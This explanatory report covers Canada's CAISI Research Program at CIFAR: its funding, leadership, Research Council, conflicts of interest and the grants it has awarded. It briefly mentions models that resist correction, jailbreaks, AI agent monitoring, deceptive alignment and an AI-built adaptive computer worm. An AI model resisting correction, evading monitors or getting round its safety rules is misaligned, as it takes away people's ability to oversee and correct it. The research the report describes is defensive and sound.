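# The CAISI Research Program at CIFAR: structure, leadership and priorities

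## What is the CAISI Research Program, and where does it fit in Canada's AI safety work?

The CAISI Research Program at CIFAR funds research on AI safety, meaning how advanced AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It is part of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body that the Canadian government launched in November 2024. (The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI, is a different organisation.) The federal government pays for the program, and CIFAR, an independent research organisation, runs it and distributes the money to outside researchers. CAISI also has a second stream of projects, which the government directs itself. All sums here are in Canadian dollars unless stated otherwise.

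### CIFAR and the strategy of 2017

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a registered charity in Toronto that brings together and funds researchers from many disciplines. It is supported by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, as well as foundations, companies and private donors. CIFAR has been involved in AI policy since 2017, when the federal government launched the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. This was the world's first national AI strategy, according to a *Question Period Note* (2026) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a briefing prepared for the minister who answers for AI in Parliament. ISED is the department that handles industrial policy, and it houses CAISI.

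The first phase of the strategy provided $125 million to attract AI researchers to Canada, train more of them and keep them there. The government put CIFAR in charge of that work. The second phase, which runs from 2021 to 2031, added $443.8 million and later another $174 million, and expanded the strategy to include business adoption and technical standards. CIFAR's share of the second phase is $208 million over ten years, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

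The strategy led to three national AI institutes: Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. They conduct research, provide academic training and help companies turn research into products. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and has become one of the most prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI.

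The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program funds researchers, known as Chairs, for five-year terms, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Chairs normally belong to one of the three institutes. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Government of Canada's 2026 plan known as "AI for All", says the program has funded more than 150 researchers since it began and promises more Chairs.

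When the government wanted an organisation to coordinate research on AI safety, CIFAR already had a national network of AI researchers and seven years' experience funding them with federal money.

### The launch of CAISI

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, announced Canada's new AI safety institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. A year earlier, he had attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes, and had told The Logic that a Canadian one interested him. The federal budget of April 2024 set aside $50 million for the institute. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports these events and notes that the world's safety institutes were to meet in San Francisco the week after the launch. Canada was a founding member of their network.

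The official reasons for creating the institute were to reduce harm from AI and to help the economy. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cites expert warnings about misuse of AI in disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. In the same release, Bengio called for a more ambitious goal, "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. On the economy, Champagne told Hemmadi that people who feel safe with AI will use it, and that wider use will raise productivity.

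In "AI for All", the government still defends safety work mainly on economic grounds, as a condition of AI adoption. By its own figures, only 12 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. This argument gives an institute reason to study the deepfakes and fraud that ordinary users encounter, as well as the rarer and larger dangers that worry Bengio.

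CAISI's first budget was $50 million over five years. It came out of a $2.4 billion package for AI in the 2024 budget, of which $2 billion was for computing power and about 2 percent was for safety.

### Two streams of research

CAISI is part of ISED, where a dedicated office coordinates policy and works with foreign partners. Other organisations do most of the research and receive funding for it through two routes.

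The first route is the CAISI Research Program, run by CIFAR. ISED and CIFAR have signed a contribution agreement, the federal government's usual way of paying an outside body for a stated purpose under conditions. CIFAR receives $27 million under the agreement, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), published on CIFAR's own site. CIFAR then invites proposals, chooses among them and pays the researchers, who may be Canadian or foreign. The government calls this stream "investigator-led", meaning that scientists rather than officials come up with the projects. Some of the money also helps the three institutes hire staff scientists for safety work, according to Hemmadi.

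It is not clear how many years the $27 million covers, and neither Brooks nor Hemmadi gives a period. The agreement's entry in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, the public register of such payments, has a reference number from the third quarter of the 2024–25 fiscal year (October to December 2024), which fits the launch date. Judging from CAISI's own five-year budget, the funding most likely ends around 2029. If so, the program receives an average of $5.4 million a year, about a quarter of what CIFAR receives annually under the second phase of the 2017 strategy.

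The second route keeps the money within government. ISED has a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency, whose scientists carry out projects that serve government priorities such as cybersecurity. They also work with safety institutes abroad. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) gives the best description of this stream and reports that 13 projects have begun. Their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of AI agents that act on their own, and benchmarks for testing models. The note is dated September 2025 but describes grants that CIFAR launched that November, so officials must have revised it later, and the count of 13 dates from the end of 2025 at the earliest.

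The launch announcements imply that CIFAR's $27 million comes out of the original $50 million. If so, CIFAR's stream received slightly more than half of the money, leaving about $23 million for the NRC projects, the office at ISED and everything else.

The government side of CAISI also handles its work with other countries. It and Australia lead the international network's research on synthetic content, which is AI-generated text, images, sound and video. It has also joined tests of how models behave in different languages, led by Singapore and Britain, and contributed the work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments renewed a 2024 agreement on 13 October 2026. They promised to exchange information on frontier AI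 risks, work together on security standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The renewed agreement specifies no funding.

### Who sets the agenda

The government steers the second stream, while CIFAR steers the first with guidance from a Research Council of experts and institutional representatives.

In practice, however, the government sets broad priorities and CIFAR chooses the research within them. At the launch, the government gave the office at ISED the task of "overseeing the research agenda", with no exception for CIFAR's part. In later descriptions, ISED has said that its office leads "policy coordination" and has dropped the phrase about the research agenda, though this may be only a change of wording. CAISI has since set institute-wide priorities for 2025–26: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and how they interact with the real world,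 and developing techniques to make them safer. Almost any proposal in the field would fit these priorities. The government's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, a companion to its general Advisory Council on AI, also advises on CAISI's research priorities as one of its tasks.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) lists its work as research, joint testing with foreign counterparts, and guidance for developers, users and the public. It is not a regulator in either stream, since none of these activities would let it demand a model from a company, delay a release or impose a fine. On launch day, a senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not yet decided which risks CAISI would test for, or whether it would ask to see systems before their release. The British and American institutes were further along, but they also relied on developers to share their models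 voluntarily, and the British institute had had trouble getting access.

The government had planned to set binding rules through a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was stalled in a parliamentary committee when CAISI opened and never became law. In June 2026, ISED listed the statutes that apply to AI, naming older ones such as the Criminal Code and the Copyright Act. The government now plans new laws on privacy and online safety and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, and CAISI and CIFAR can contribute evidence to this work.

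### New money in 2026

"AI for All", which the government published on 4 June 2026, promises $50 million to expand CAISI's ability to track emerging AI risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". An ISED briefing note dated 8 June describes this money as additional to the first $50 million, which brings the announced total to $100 million. The government did not say how many years the new money would cover.

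It also did not say how much would go to CIFAR. The 2024 split would give the program roughly another $27 million, but there is no particular reason to expect the same split. Of the three purposes, only technical research plainly describes what CIFAR funds. Evaluating models is closer to the NRC's projects and to CAISI's joint testing with other governments, and monitoring new risks naturally suits an office inside a ministry. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists the $50 million alongside two other promises from the same week, about 70 more Chairs and $130 million to commercialise AI research. Both will reach the people and institutes the program draws on, whatever happens to CAISI's share.

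CIFAR's share of the new $50 million remains an open question in two sources on the federal budget of November 2026. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) mentions funding for "AI governance", which may or may not include CAISI. The highlights of the Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget's chapter on safety and sovereignty, include online safety and the protection of children but no sum for the institute, though a list of highlights leaves out a great deal.

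On 16 September 2026, the federal government committed $150 million, far more than any of the amounts above, to LawZero, Bengio's Montréal non-profit, which is trying to build a new kind of AI model. Germany added 100 million euros (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero will spend part of the money on an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

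The Canadian contribution is three times CAISI's original budget, more than five times what CIFAR received for the research program, and one and a half times everything Ottawa has announced for CAISI since 2024. However, LawZero (2026) described the joint commitment as "up to" $300 million, so the final amount could be lower. LawZero also has different expenses from CIFAR. Developing an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power, whereas CIFAR spreads much less money over many teams of researchers, most of whom already have university salaries. Still, by September 2026 the largest federal funding commitment to AI safety was to a single organisation with one technical idea, outside the institute the government had set up for AI safety less than two years before.

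## Who leads the program, and who decides what it funds?

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, are the Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program. CIFAR announced their appointment on 12 December 2024, a month after CAISI launched. They provide scientific leadership and chair the program's Research Council, which advises CIFAR and reviews proposals. CIFAR probably makes the final decision on grants, though its descriptions of the Council's powers conflict.

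### The Co-Directors

Papernot works on the security and privacy of machine learning, the techniques by which modern AI systems learn from data. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute. Brooks (2024) interviewed both Co-Directors for CIFAR's website in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*. Papernot said his group pays particular attention to how AI algorithms perform under attack, which gives it a "worst-case perspective". The group's work on privacy also led it to machine unlearning, the removal of data from an AI system that has already learned from it.

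Régis holds her Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila and works on human rights, health care and the international governance of AI. She told Brooks that she wants ways to monitor an AI system throughout its life and to respond when it causes legal or social harm. She also wants countries to agree on common "red lines". According to Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, she had co-chaired the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. AI Standards Hub's undated profile, *Prof Catherine Régis*, lists another chair, in science diplomacy and the global governance of AI.

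Papernot and Régis both think that safety helps AI spread. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports a CIFAR webinar in February 2025 at which Papernot called safety "a prerequisite" for adopting AI, and Régis said that people will not adopt AI if they think it is unsafe. They also said that the program would start with current and emerging risks rather than human extinction. The government makes much the same economic case for CAISI. But in June 2025 Régis said she was worried that governments had begun to emphasise adoption over safety, according to infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. She suggested in the same article that Canada could use its research strength as a form of soft power.

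The program's budget is also tiny compared with those of the companies whose products it studies. Amazon alone expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, enough to pay for the $27 million program every two hours. Régis told the webinar that she saw no easy solution, but that the gap would keep growing without independent public research. In a partly technical answer, Papernot said researchers could develop audits that need fewer resources outside the industry, for example by using cryptography to shift the work of testing a system for a particular property onto its developer.

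By September 2026 Papernot was calling for independent testing of powerful models before companies release them. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, he proposed that universities examine new models for cybersecurity threats, acting as a "transparency bridge". In June of that year, his lab had shown how to use free AI models to build a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, taking over machines and using their computing power. The team published the work to give defenders time to prepare. Papernot argued that AI mostly exposes how weak existing cybersecurity is, because it makes attacks much cheaper, and that stronger authentication and better protection of critical systems would be an easier remedy than a sophisticated AI defence. Since CAISI is not a regulator, his proposal depends on voluntary agreements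 or new law.

### The Research Council

CIFAR started recruiting for the Council before naming the Co-Directors. It advertised three seats for members at large, open to anyone active in Canadian AI, from any discipline or sector, with interest and expertise in AI safety. Applicants had until 16 December 2024 to send a CV and a statement of up to 250 words. CIFAR said members would meet monthly on Zoom and receive a small annual honorarium, but did not give the amount.

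On 3 February 2025, CIFAR announced nine council members besides the Co-Directors. The table shows the positions they held at the time, as listed in Brooks (2025), *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*.

| Member | Role | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathias Lécuyer | Assistant professor of computer science | University of British Columbia |
| Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac | Director of AI Trust & Safety | Amii |
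| Joel Martin | Chief Digital Research Officer and Chief Science Officer | NRC |
| Sheila McIlraith | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, professor of computer science | Vector Institute, University of Toronto |
| Deval Pandya | Vice President of AI Engineering | Vector Institute |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Vice President of Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | Mila |
| Reihaneh Rabbany | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, assistant professor of computer science | Mila, McGill University |
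| Geoffrey Rockwell | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, professor of philosophy and media studies | Amii, University of Alberta |
| Elissa Strome | Executive Director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | CIFAR |

Eight of the eleven people on the Council, counting the Co-Directors, belong to a national AI institute: three to Vector, three to Mila and two to Amii. Lécuyer, Martin and Strome do not. Among the nine in the table, each institute has one senior manager and one Chair, which looks deliberate. Five of the eleven held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs when CIFAR announced the Council, and Lécuyer became the sixth in 2026, according to CIFAR's *Mathias Lécuyer*.

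Nobody on the list represents ISED, but Martin works for the federal government at the NRC, so CAISI's two research streams share at least one person. CIFAR had invited applications from every sector, but no member's listed employer is a company or an advocacy group. Brooks does not say which members took the three at-large seats.

The leadership appears stable. Papernot and Régis were still Co-Directors in February 2026, when Brooks (2026) quoted them in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. There is less evidence about the other members. *CIFAR AI Safety Catalyst Grants for Sociotechnical AI Research*, on the commercial grant-search site Granted AI, includes a copy of CIFAR's program page from late March 2026 or later. The copy lists the same eleven positions but no names, so new people may now hold some of them.

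### From priority to award

At the program's launch, Brooks named the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, as the initial roadmap for its priorities. CAISI has since added its own. The clearest record of how priorities become grants is CIFAR's October 2025 call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, which offered researchers in the social sciences and humanities up to $70,000 a year for up to two years.

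Applicants had six weeks, from 3 October to 14 November. They had to explain in no more than seven pages their project and how it addressed CAISI's priority areas, which included synthetic content, risk governance and alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions). These government priorities carry no separate weight in the scoring, and CIFAR also welcomed topics it had not listed.

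The Council and external experts were to judge the proposals together. Potential societal impact counted for 35 percent of the score, originality and significance for 25 percent, the applicants' research excellence and the project's feasibility for 15 percent each, and the mix of disciplines on the team for 10 percent. The external experts matter in a round like this one because only two professors on the Council, Régis and Rockwell, work mainly outside computing.

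CIFAR expected decisions in January 2026 and announced eight projects on 28 March, according to Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. It had planned to fund up to six. The first Catalyst round also grew. Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*, reported a plan for up to six grants, and CIFAR awarded ten. CIFAR did not explain in its announcements who enlarged the rounds, or why.

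For Solution Networks, the larger grants to teams, CIFAR first took expressions of interest, from 4 March to 15 April 2025. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) reported the two winning teams in November. Four other Canadian projects received money through the Alignment Project, the international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. In reporting those awards, Brooks does not mention the Council having any role in choosing the projects.

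It is less clear who makes the final decision. In December 2024 Brooks wrote that the Council would "advise and guide" CIFAR, and also that it would meet monthly to "set priorities and make funding decisions". Two months later Brooks described only an advisory role, and the recruitment notice for the Council also mentioned advice and guidance. The October 2025 call lists the Council and external experts as reviewers but does not name anyone who approves their choices.

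Most likely, the Council recommends projects and CIFAR, which received the federal money and has to account for it, makes the awards. If CIFAR normally accepts the recommendations, the Council decides in practice, and both descriptions are roughly right. CIFAR's calls and announcements don't include minutes, scores or names of external reviewers that would settle the question.

CIFAR's staff do the program's daily work. A program manager for AI safety looks after the Council, the grant calls and their evaluation, and events. Staff also offer to introduce applicants to researchers in other disciplines and help successful teams recruit postdoctoral fellows.

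Strome represents CIFAR on the Council and speaks for the program in public. She also heads the strategy under which CIFAR funds the Chairs, and in February 2025 she was a member of the federal government's AI Advisory Council. In BetaKit's November 2024 article *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy*, she argued that the federal government had to lead CAISI as a whole because cooperation with other countries requires policy and diplomatic expertise.

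### Independence and conflicts of interest

CIFAR regularly calls the program independent. Davidson (2026) uses the word in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, and two months later called the program CAISI's "independent scientific research engine", one sentence after noting that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) funds the projects. ISED describes the relationship differently in *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*: "Through CIFAR, we fund Canadian and international experts".

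The program seems to have real freedom from ISED in choosing projects. The department has no seat on the Council, external experts help judge the proposals, and there is no public sign that officials have blocked or imposed a project. Still, the department sets the terms of the funding. The Government of Canada's public register shows that the agreement with CIFAR runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, so the $27 million has to cover that period. The expected results include knowledge for policymakers and the training and retention of skilled researchers. The register entry omits the text of the agreement, so the public cannot check there whether ISED may approve priorities, see projects before CIFAR awards them, or end the funding early.

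Companies have no seat on the Council either. However, according to Lowey, Régis said at the February 2025 webinar that the program would choose questions relevant to industry and stay in touch with companies through the three institutes.

The program is least independent of the researchers it funds. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported that all ten projects in the first Catalyst round included someone from a national institute, and that one of the ten grants went to a sitting member of the Council. Sheila McIlraith received $100,000 to develop formal rules for limiting the risks of AI agents. CIFAR had announced her membership of the Council more than three weeks before applications closed. Brooks does not mention whether she withdrew from the review, though she may well have, and a grant in her own specialty is not evidence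 of favouritism. She is the only Council member among the grant recipients CIFAR had announced by the end of March 2026.

The national institutes have a stake in what the program funds. They have people on the Council and a guaranteed place on every winning team. Each Solution Network had to include at least one person with a faculty or staff position at a national institute, according to Memorial University's summary of the rules for applicants, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*. In *Amii Trust & Safety*, Lefaivre Škopac (2026), who sits on the Council and directs Amii's safety work, describes Amii as a "key partner" in the program and highlights grants led by its researchers. CIFAR's position is also awkward, since nearly half of the original Council held Chairs that it funds.

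The October 2025 call contains no conflict-of-interest rule. CIFAR may have a general policy that covers its reviewers, but the call does not refer to one.

There are reasonable grounds for drawing the Council from the same small community, but they don't justify leaving the public to guess who took part in which decision. AI safety is a new field, as Régis pointed out in June 2025, and a limited number of people in Canada can tell a sound technical proposal from a weak one. Many of them work at the three institutes because the federal strategy has attracted them there over the years. Excluding everyone with an institute affiliation would remove eight of the Council's eleven members. Barring members from applying for grants would make it hard to recruit active researchers, especially for a small honorarium. CIFAR could easily publish its rule on conflicts of interest and a list of withdrawals,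 and it could send applications from members' own institutes to reviewers abroad.

Under the October 2025 call, grant holders must report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. They must also present their findings to the Council and at the program's annual meeting. Lowey reports that the program's research will generally be public and open source. This lets outsiders judge the results even if they cannot see how the Council chose the projects. CIFAR published its own review of the program's first year in January 2026, but its announcements mention no outside evaluation.

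## Which risks does the program put first, and what has it paid for?

The program puts harms that AI already causes, or soon could, ahead of longer-term dangers. Its leaders began with disinformation, deepfakes, bias and privacy, and by January 2026 CIFAR also listed the loss of human control over AI systems. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects worth about $4.5 million, a sixth of its $27 million in federal funding. Eleven deal mainly with disinformation, bias and similar harms, and seven with keeping AI under human control or in line with human values.

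### Changing priorities

CIFAR started with broad aims, promising on its first web page for the program to address "both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI systems". At the launch in November 2024, Brooks mentioned three areas in which Canadians were already working: detecting AI-generated disinformation, making AI safe for high-risk uses such as health care, and protecting privacy.

Bengio's international report, the program's first roadmap, did little to narrow down which risks to put first. The full version, published in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, is 298 pages long and draws on 96 researchers and officials. The risks in it, as Hemmadi summarised them, range from hacking and the design of diseases to discrimination, lost jobs and AI agents hijacked by attackers. The report makes no recommendations, and its contributors disagree about how serious the dangers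 are, so a funder can use it to find open questions but not to decide which to fund first.

In their February 2025 webinar, Papernot and Régis put current and emerging risks ahead of human extinction. Lowey reported that they also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, such as its energy use, to save money and keep the focus on safety. Papernot did include the less familiar problem of training AI on text and images that other AI systems produced. Developers increasingly do this, and nobody fully understands the consequences. The resulting models might become unstable under attack or fail to learn how varied the real world is.

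A good argument for this order is that researchers can already observe and measure deepfakes and biased decisions, and a small program can make a visible difference to them. The argument against it is that methods for controlling advanced AI may take many years to develop, in which case a funder that waits for the danger to become obvious will have started too late.

CIFAR moved somewhat closer to the second view in its October 2025 call for projects in the social sciences and humanities. It emphasised the risks of "leading-edge frontier models" and suggested studying which institutions should oversee them, how AI's objectives might diverge from human values, and what AI regulators could learn from nuclear governance and aviation. It also suggested more immediate topics, including fraud, political manipulation and AI literacy.

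In the January 2026 review of the program's first year, Davidson described three groups of risk: bias, discrimination and disinformation; cyberattacks and models that give wrong or unreliable information; and malfunctions, including the loss of human control and oversight as AI systems become more autonomous. Loss of control is a clear addition to the near-term risks that Lowey listed a year earlier. Its inclusion doesn't mean that CIFAR now puts human extinction first, because the term can also cover ordinary cases, such as a programmer who no longer understands what an AI coding assistant has done.

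### Grants and sums

CIFAR has awarded three kinds of grant. One of them, Catalyst Projects, provides small grants for new ideas. In the first round, each team received $100,000 for one year, which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. The second round was for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars, who could receive less per year but for longer, and could spend up to a fifth of their budget on computing.

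Solution Networks are meant to build something people can use. CIFAR ran such networks on diabetes, medical imaging and other subjects before it created the safety program. Each team has two co-directors and up to four other members. According to Memorial University's summary of the 2026 competition rules, CIFAR excluded purely technical proposals and those that mainly aim to advance a field of study.

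The Alignment Project, a British-led international fund, has more than £15 million to distribute. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists governments, charities and companies among the fund's backers, including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. CIFAR contributed up to $1 million, reserved for Canadian research. The four Canadian grants are therefore much smaller than the fund's maximum, though recipients also get computing resources and expert support.

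| Announced | Type of grant | Projects | Amount per project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst | 10 | $100,000 for one year | $1 million |
| November 2025 | Solution Network | 2 | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | $165,000 for one year, with a possible second | $660,000 for the first year, up to $1 million in all |
| March 2026 | Catalyst, social sciences and humanities | 8 | Up to $70,000 a year for up to two years | Up to $1.12 million |

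The first two rounds add up to the $2.4 million that CIFAR reported for 2025. All four rounds come to about $4.5 million if CIFAR spends its whole commitment to the Alignment Project. After the first year, $340,000 of that commitment remains, enough to fund only two of the four teams for a second year at the same rate.

The total is only a rough guide to what the program has spent. CIFAR pays some of these grants over two years, so it had not yet spent all the money when it announced them. The International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in developing countries, is paying part of the cost of one Solution Network, and CIFAR hasn't said how much. The $27 million also has to cover staff, meetings and work that the national institutes run themselves, none of which is in the table. So CIFAR was not necessarily behind schedule, even though it had announced grants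 worth a sixth of the money when about a third of the agreement's term had passed.

CIFAR planned to choose up to three teams for a further round of Solution Networks in 2026, with expressions of interest due by 21 April. The two topics, synthetic content and AI safety in the Global South, closely match those of its existing networks. In June, CIFAR still listed only those two networks, and it does not appear to have announced any winners since. Three more networks at the 2025 rate would cost $2.1 million and bring the announced total to about a quarter of the $27 million.

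### The projects by type of risk

CIFAR has not published a breakdown of its projects by risk. The independent tally below is based on short project descriptions by Brooks (June 2025, November 2025 and February 2026) and Davidson (March 2026). Each project appears once, under its main risk. The amounts assume that every team in the second Catalyst round receives the maximum and that the Alignment Project grants last one year.

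| Main risk | Subjects | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, fake content and manipulation | Foreign disinformation; tampering with the databases behind search and chatbots; fake evidence in court; AI that corrects false beliefs; chatbots' effect on political views; biased AI advice in public consultations; simulated empathy in health care | 7 | $1,460,000 |
| Misalignment and loss of human control | Monitoring AI agents; teaching agents to reason about norms through debate; formal rules for agents; programmers' control over AI-written code; groups of interacting agents; retraining models that resist correction; aligning models with the public's preferences | 7 | $870,000 |
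| Unreliable or insecure systems | Automated searches for weaknesses in language models; self-driving chemistry laboratories; safety testing for robots, vehicles and coding tools; very rare failures; certification of AI for professional work | 5 | $605,000 |
| Bias, privacy and rights | Bias against Nigerian Pidgin; private data and explicit content in generative models; AI that ignores social context; Indigenous governance of AI | 4 | $1,080,000 |
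| Basic science | Physics data for studying how models learn | 1 | $165,000 |

The awards fit the February 2025 priorities fairly well. Eleven of the 24 projects deal with disinformation, manipulation, bias, privacy and rights, and they received about 60 percent of the money. Seven projects deal with control and alignment, and they received about a fifth. Much of the funding gap comes from the two Solution Networks, which are by far the largest grants and both deal with present-day harms. Without those two grants, the shares are 41 percent and 31 percent.

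The classification of four projects is debatable. The study of simulated empathy could count as alignment research, since its description cites the risk of "deceptive alignment", and so could the work on rare failures, which the Alignment Project funds. The projects on AI-written code and public preferences have little to do with an AI system escaping human control. Depending on how these four are classified, the control group contains between five and nine projects.

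Even so, CIFAR funded research on longer-term problems from the beginning. In the first round, four months after the webinar, it gave Bengio a grant to uncover the hidden reasons behind a language model's output. He aims to turn this work into a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Gillian Hadfield, who also received a grant in that round, is using debates between AI agents to test and improve how they reason about human norms.

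CIFAR includes cyberattacks in its second group of risks, but none of the 24 projects is mainly about criminals or states using AI to break into computers. This may be because cybersecurity is a priority of the government's own research stream. No project is mainly about AI helping someone make a biological weapon either, although Bengio's report covers that danger.

The tally only partly reflects what CIFAR wants, because researchers propose the projects. A subject may be missing because nobody submitted a good application. Before the first Solution Networks competition, for example, CIFAR said one suitable problem would be how developers, users and regulators could share information about weaknesses in AI systems, but neither winning team is working on that.

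### The two Solution Networks

Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo lead the network on synthetic content in courts. They are concerned about forged images and videos, and about legal documents containing material invented by a chatbot. Forgery used to take time and money, and many people in court cannot afford an expert to examine a suspicious video. The team plans a free, open-source framework for flagging possible fakes. The framework's intended users include judicial officers, clerks and people who represent themselves, according to Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*.

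Grossman wants a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". This matters because both kinds of error can be serious. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* points out that a court that misses a fake may convict an innocent person. Wrongly distrusting a real video can also harm a defendant, since the court may throw out evidence that would have cleared them. The team said that a tool that got 50 to 70 percent of the way to ruling out fakes would be a big step forward. Whether it would be depends on how often it raises false alarms and whether judges treat its output as a hint or as proof.

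The other network, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, so a moderation system may remove harmless posts. The researchers plan to create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, and open-source tools for finding and reducing the bias. People in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and models.

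### CIPHER and foreign disinformation

CIPHER, one of the first Catalyst projects, is a tool for detecting foreign influence campaigns. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are developing it. Its AI can process several kinds of media and search far more material than people could read. Human experts help train the system and check its work.

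Human oversight is especially useful here because influence campaigns often repeat opinions that many citizens sincerely hold. A system that classified messages only by their content could easily flag a genuine critic of the government as a foreign agent.

In June 2025 the researchers planned to distribute CIPHER through a worldwide network of civil society organisations. A year later, Amii reported that CIPHER had attracted early-stage investment and was turning from a research project into a platform for Canadian institutions. This is the clearest sign of practical progress from any of the 24 projects, but it does not show that the tool is accurate, and neither CIFAR nor Amii has said in its announcements how many campaigns CIPHER has found or how often it is wrong. Private investment may also make it harder to keep the tool open source, which is the program's general policy for its research.

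### Measuring very rare failures

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is trying to measure language model failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. These include jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and subtler violations of those rules. Her project is one of two at Amii that receive Alignment Project funding, according to Amii (2026).

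If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10 million replies, a tester who checks a million replies has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. Yet over a billion replies, the model will produce about 100 dangerous ones. The same test would probably also find nothing wrong with a model ten times safer, so it could not show which model was safer. This is why Jiang's problem matters to anyone who wants to set a safety standard.

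She plans to use statistical methods that other fields developed for rare events. Brooks does not say which ones, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of how such a method can work. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. The tester scores each output by how close it comes to a failure, estimates how many outputs pass a first threshold, and then how many of those pass the next. Multiplying these proportions gives the chance of the failure itself:

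P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(failure, given the last step)

Seven steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined probability of one in 10 million, and the tester can estimate each step from a modest number of samples. The paper covers probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

A method like this depends on good scores. If a model can go from a harmless answer to a disastrous one with nothing in between, the intermediate steps will reveal little. An estimate also applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester considered. Someone attempting a jailbreak chooses prompts that are likely to work, so the model may fail much more often on those prompts than on average. Jiang's grant runs for one year from early 2026, and CIFAR's announcement describes her plans, not results.

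### Chatbots and political opinions

Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are studying whether people become easier to persuade when they talk to the same chatbot repeatedly. Other researchers have shown that a single conversation with a chatbot can change someone's beliefs. Much less is known about repeated conversations, which are how many people now use AI.

Sevi and Mekik plan a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of voters. Some participants will have one conversation with a chatbot, while others will return for several. The researchers will compare how much each group's political attitudes and trust in the chatbot change.

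They also want to separate two possible reasons for any difference. People may come to trust a chatbot because it is familiar, or it may become more persuasive by using what they said earlier. If personalisation is the main cause, companies could limit what a chatbot remembers about a user's politics, but this would not help much if familiarity is enough.

The design suits the question well, but as in many studies, some participants will drop out between conversations. Those who dislike or distrust the chatbot may be the most likely to leave, which would make it look more persuasive than it is. The study measures attitudes, which do not always determine how people vote. CIFAR has published the plan but not the number of participants or any findings.

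### Research papers

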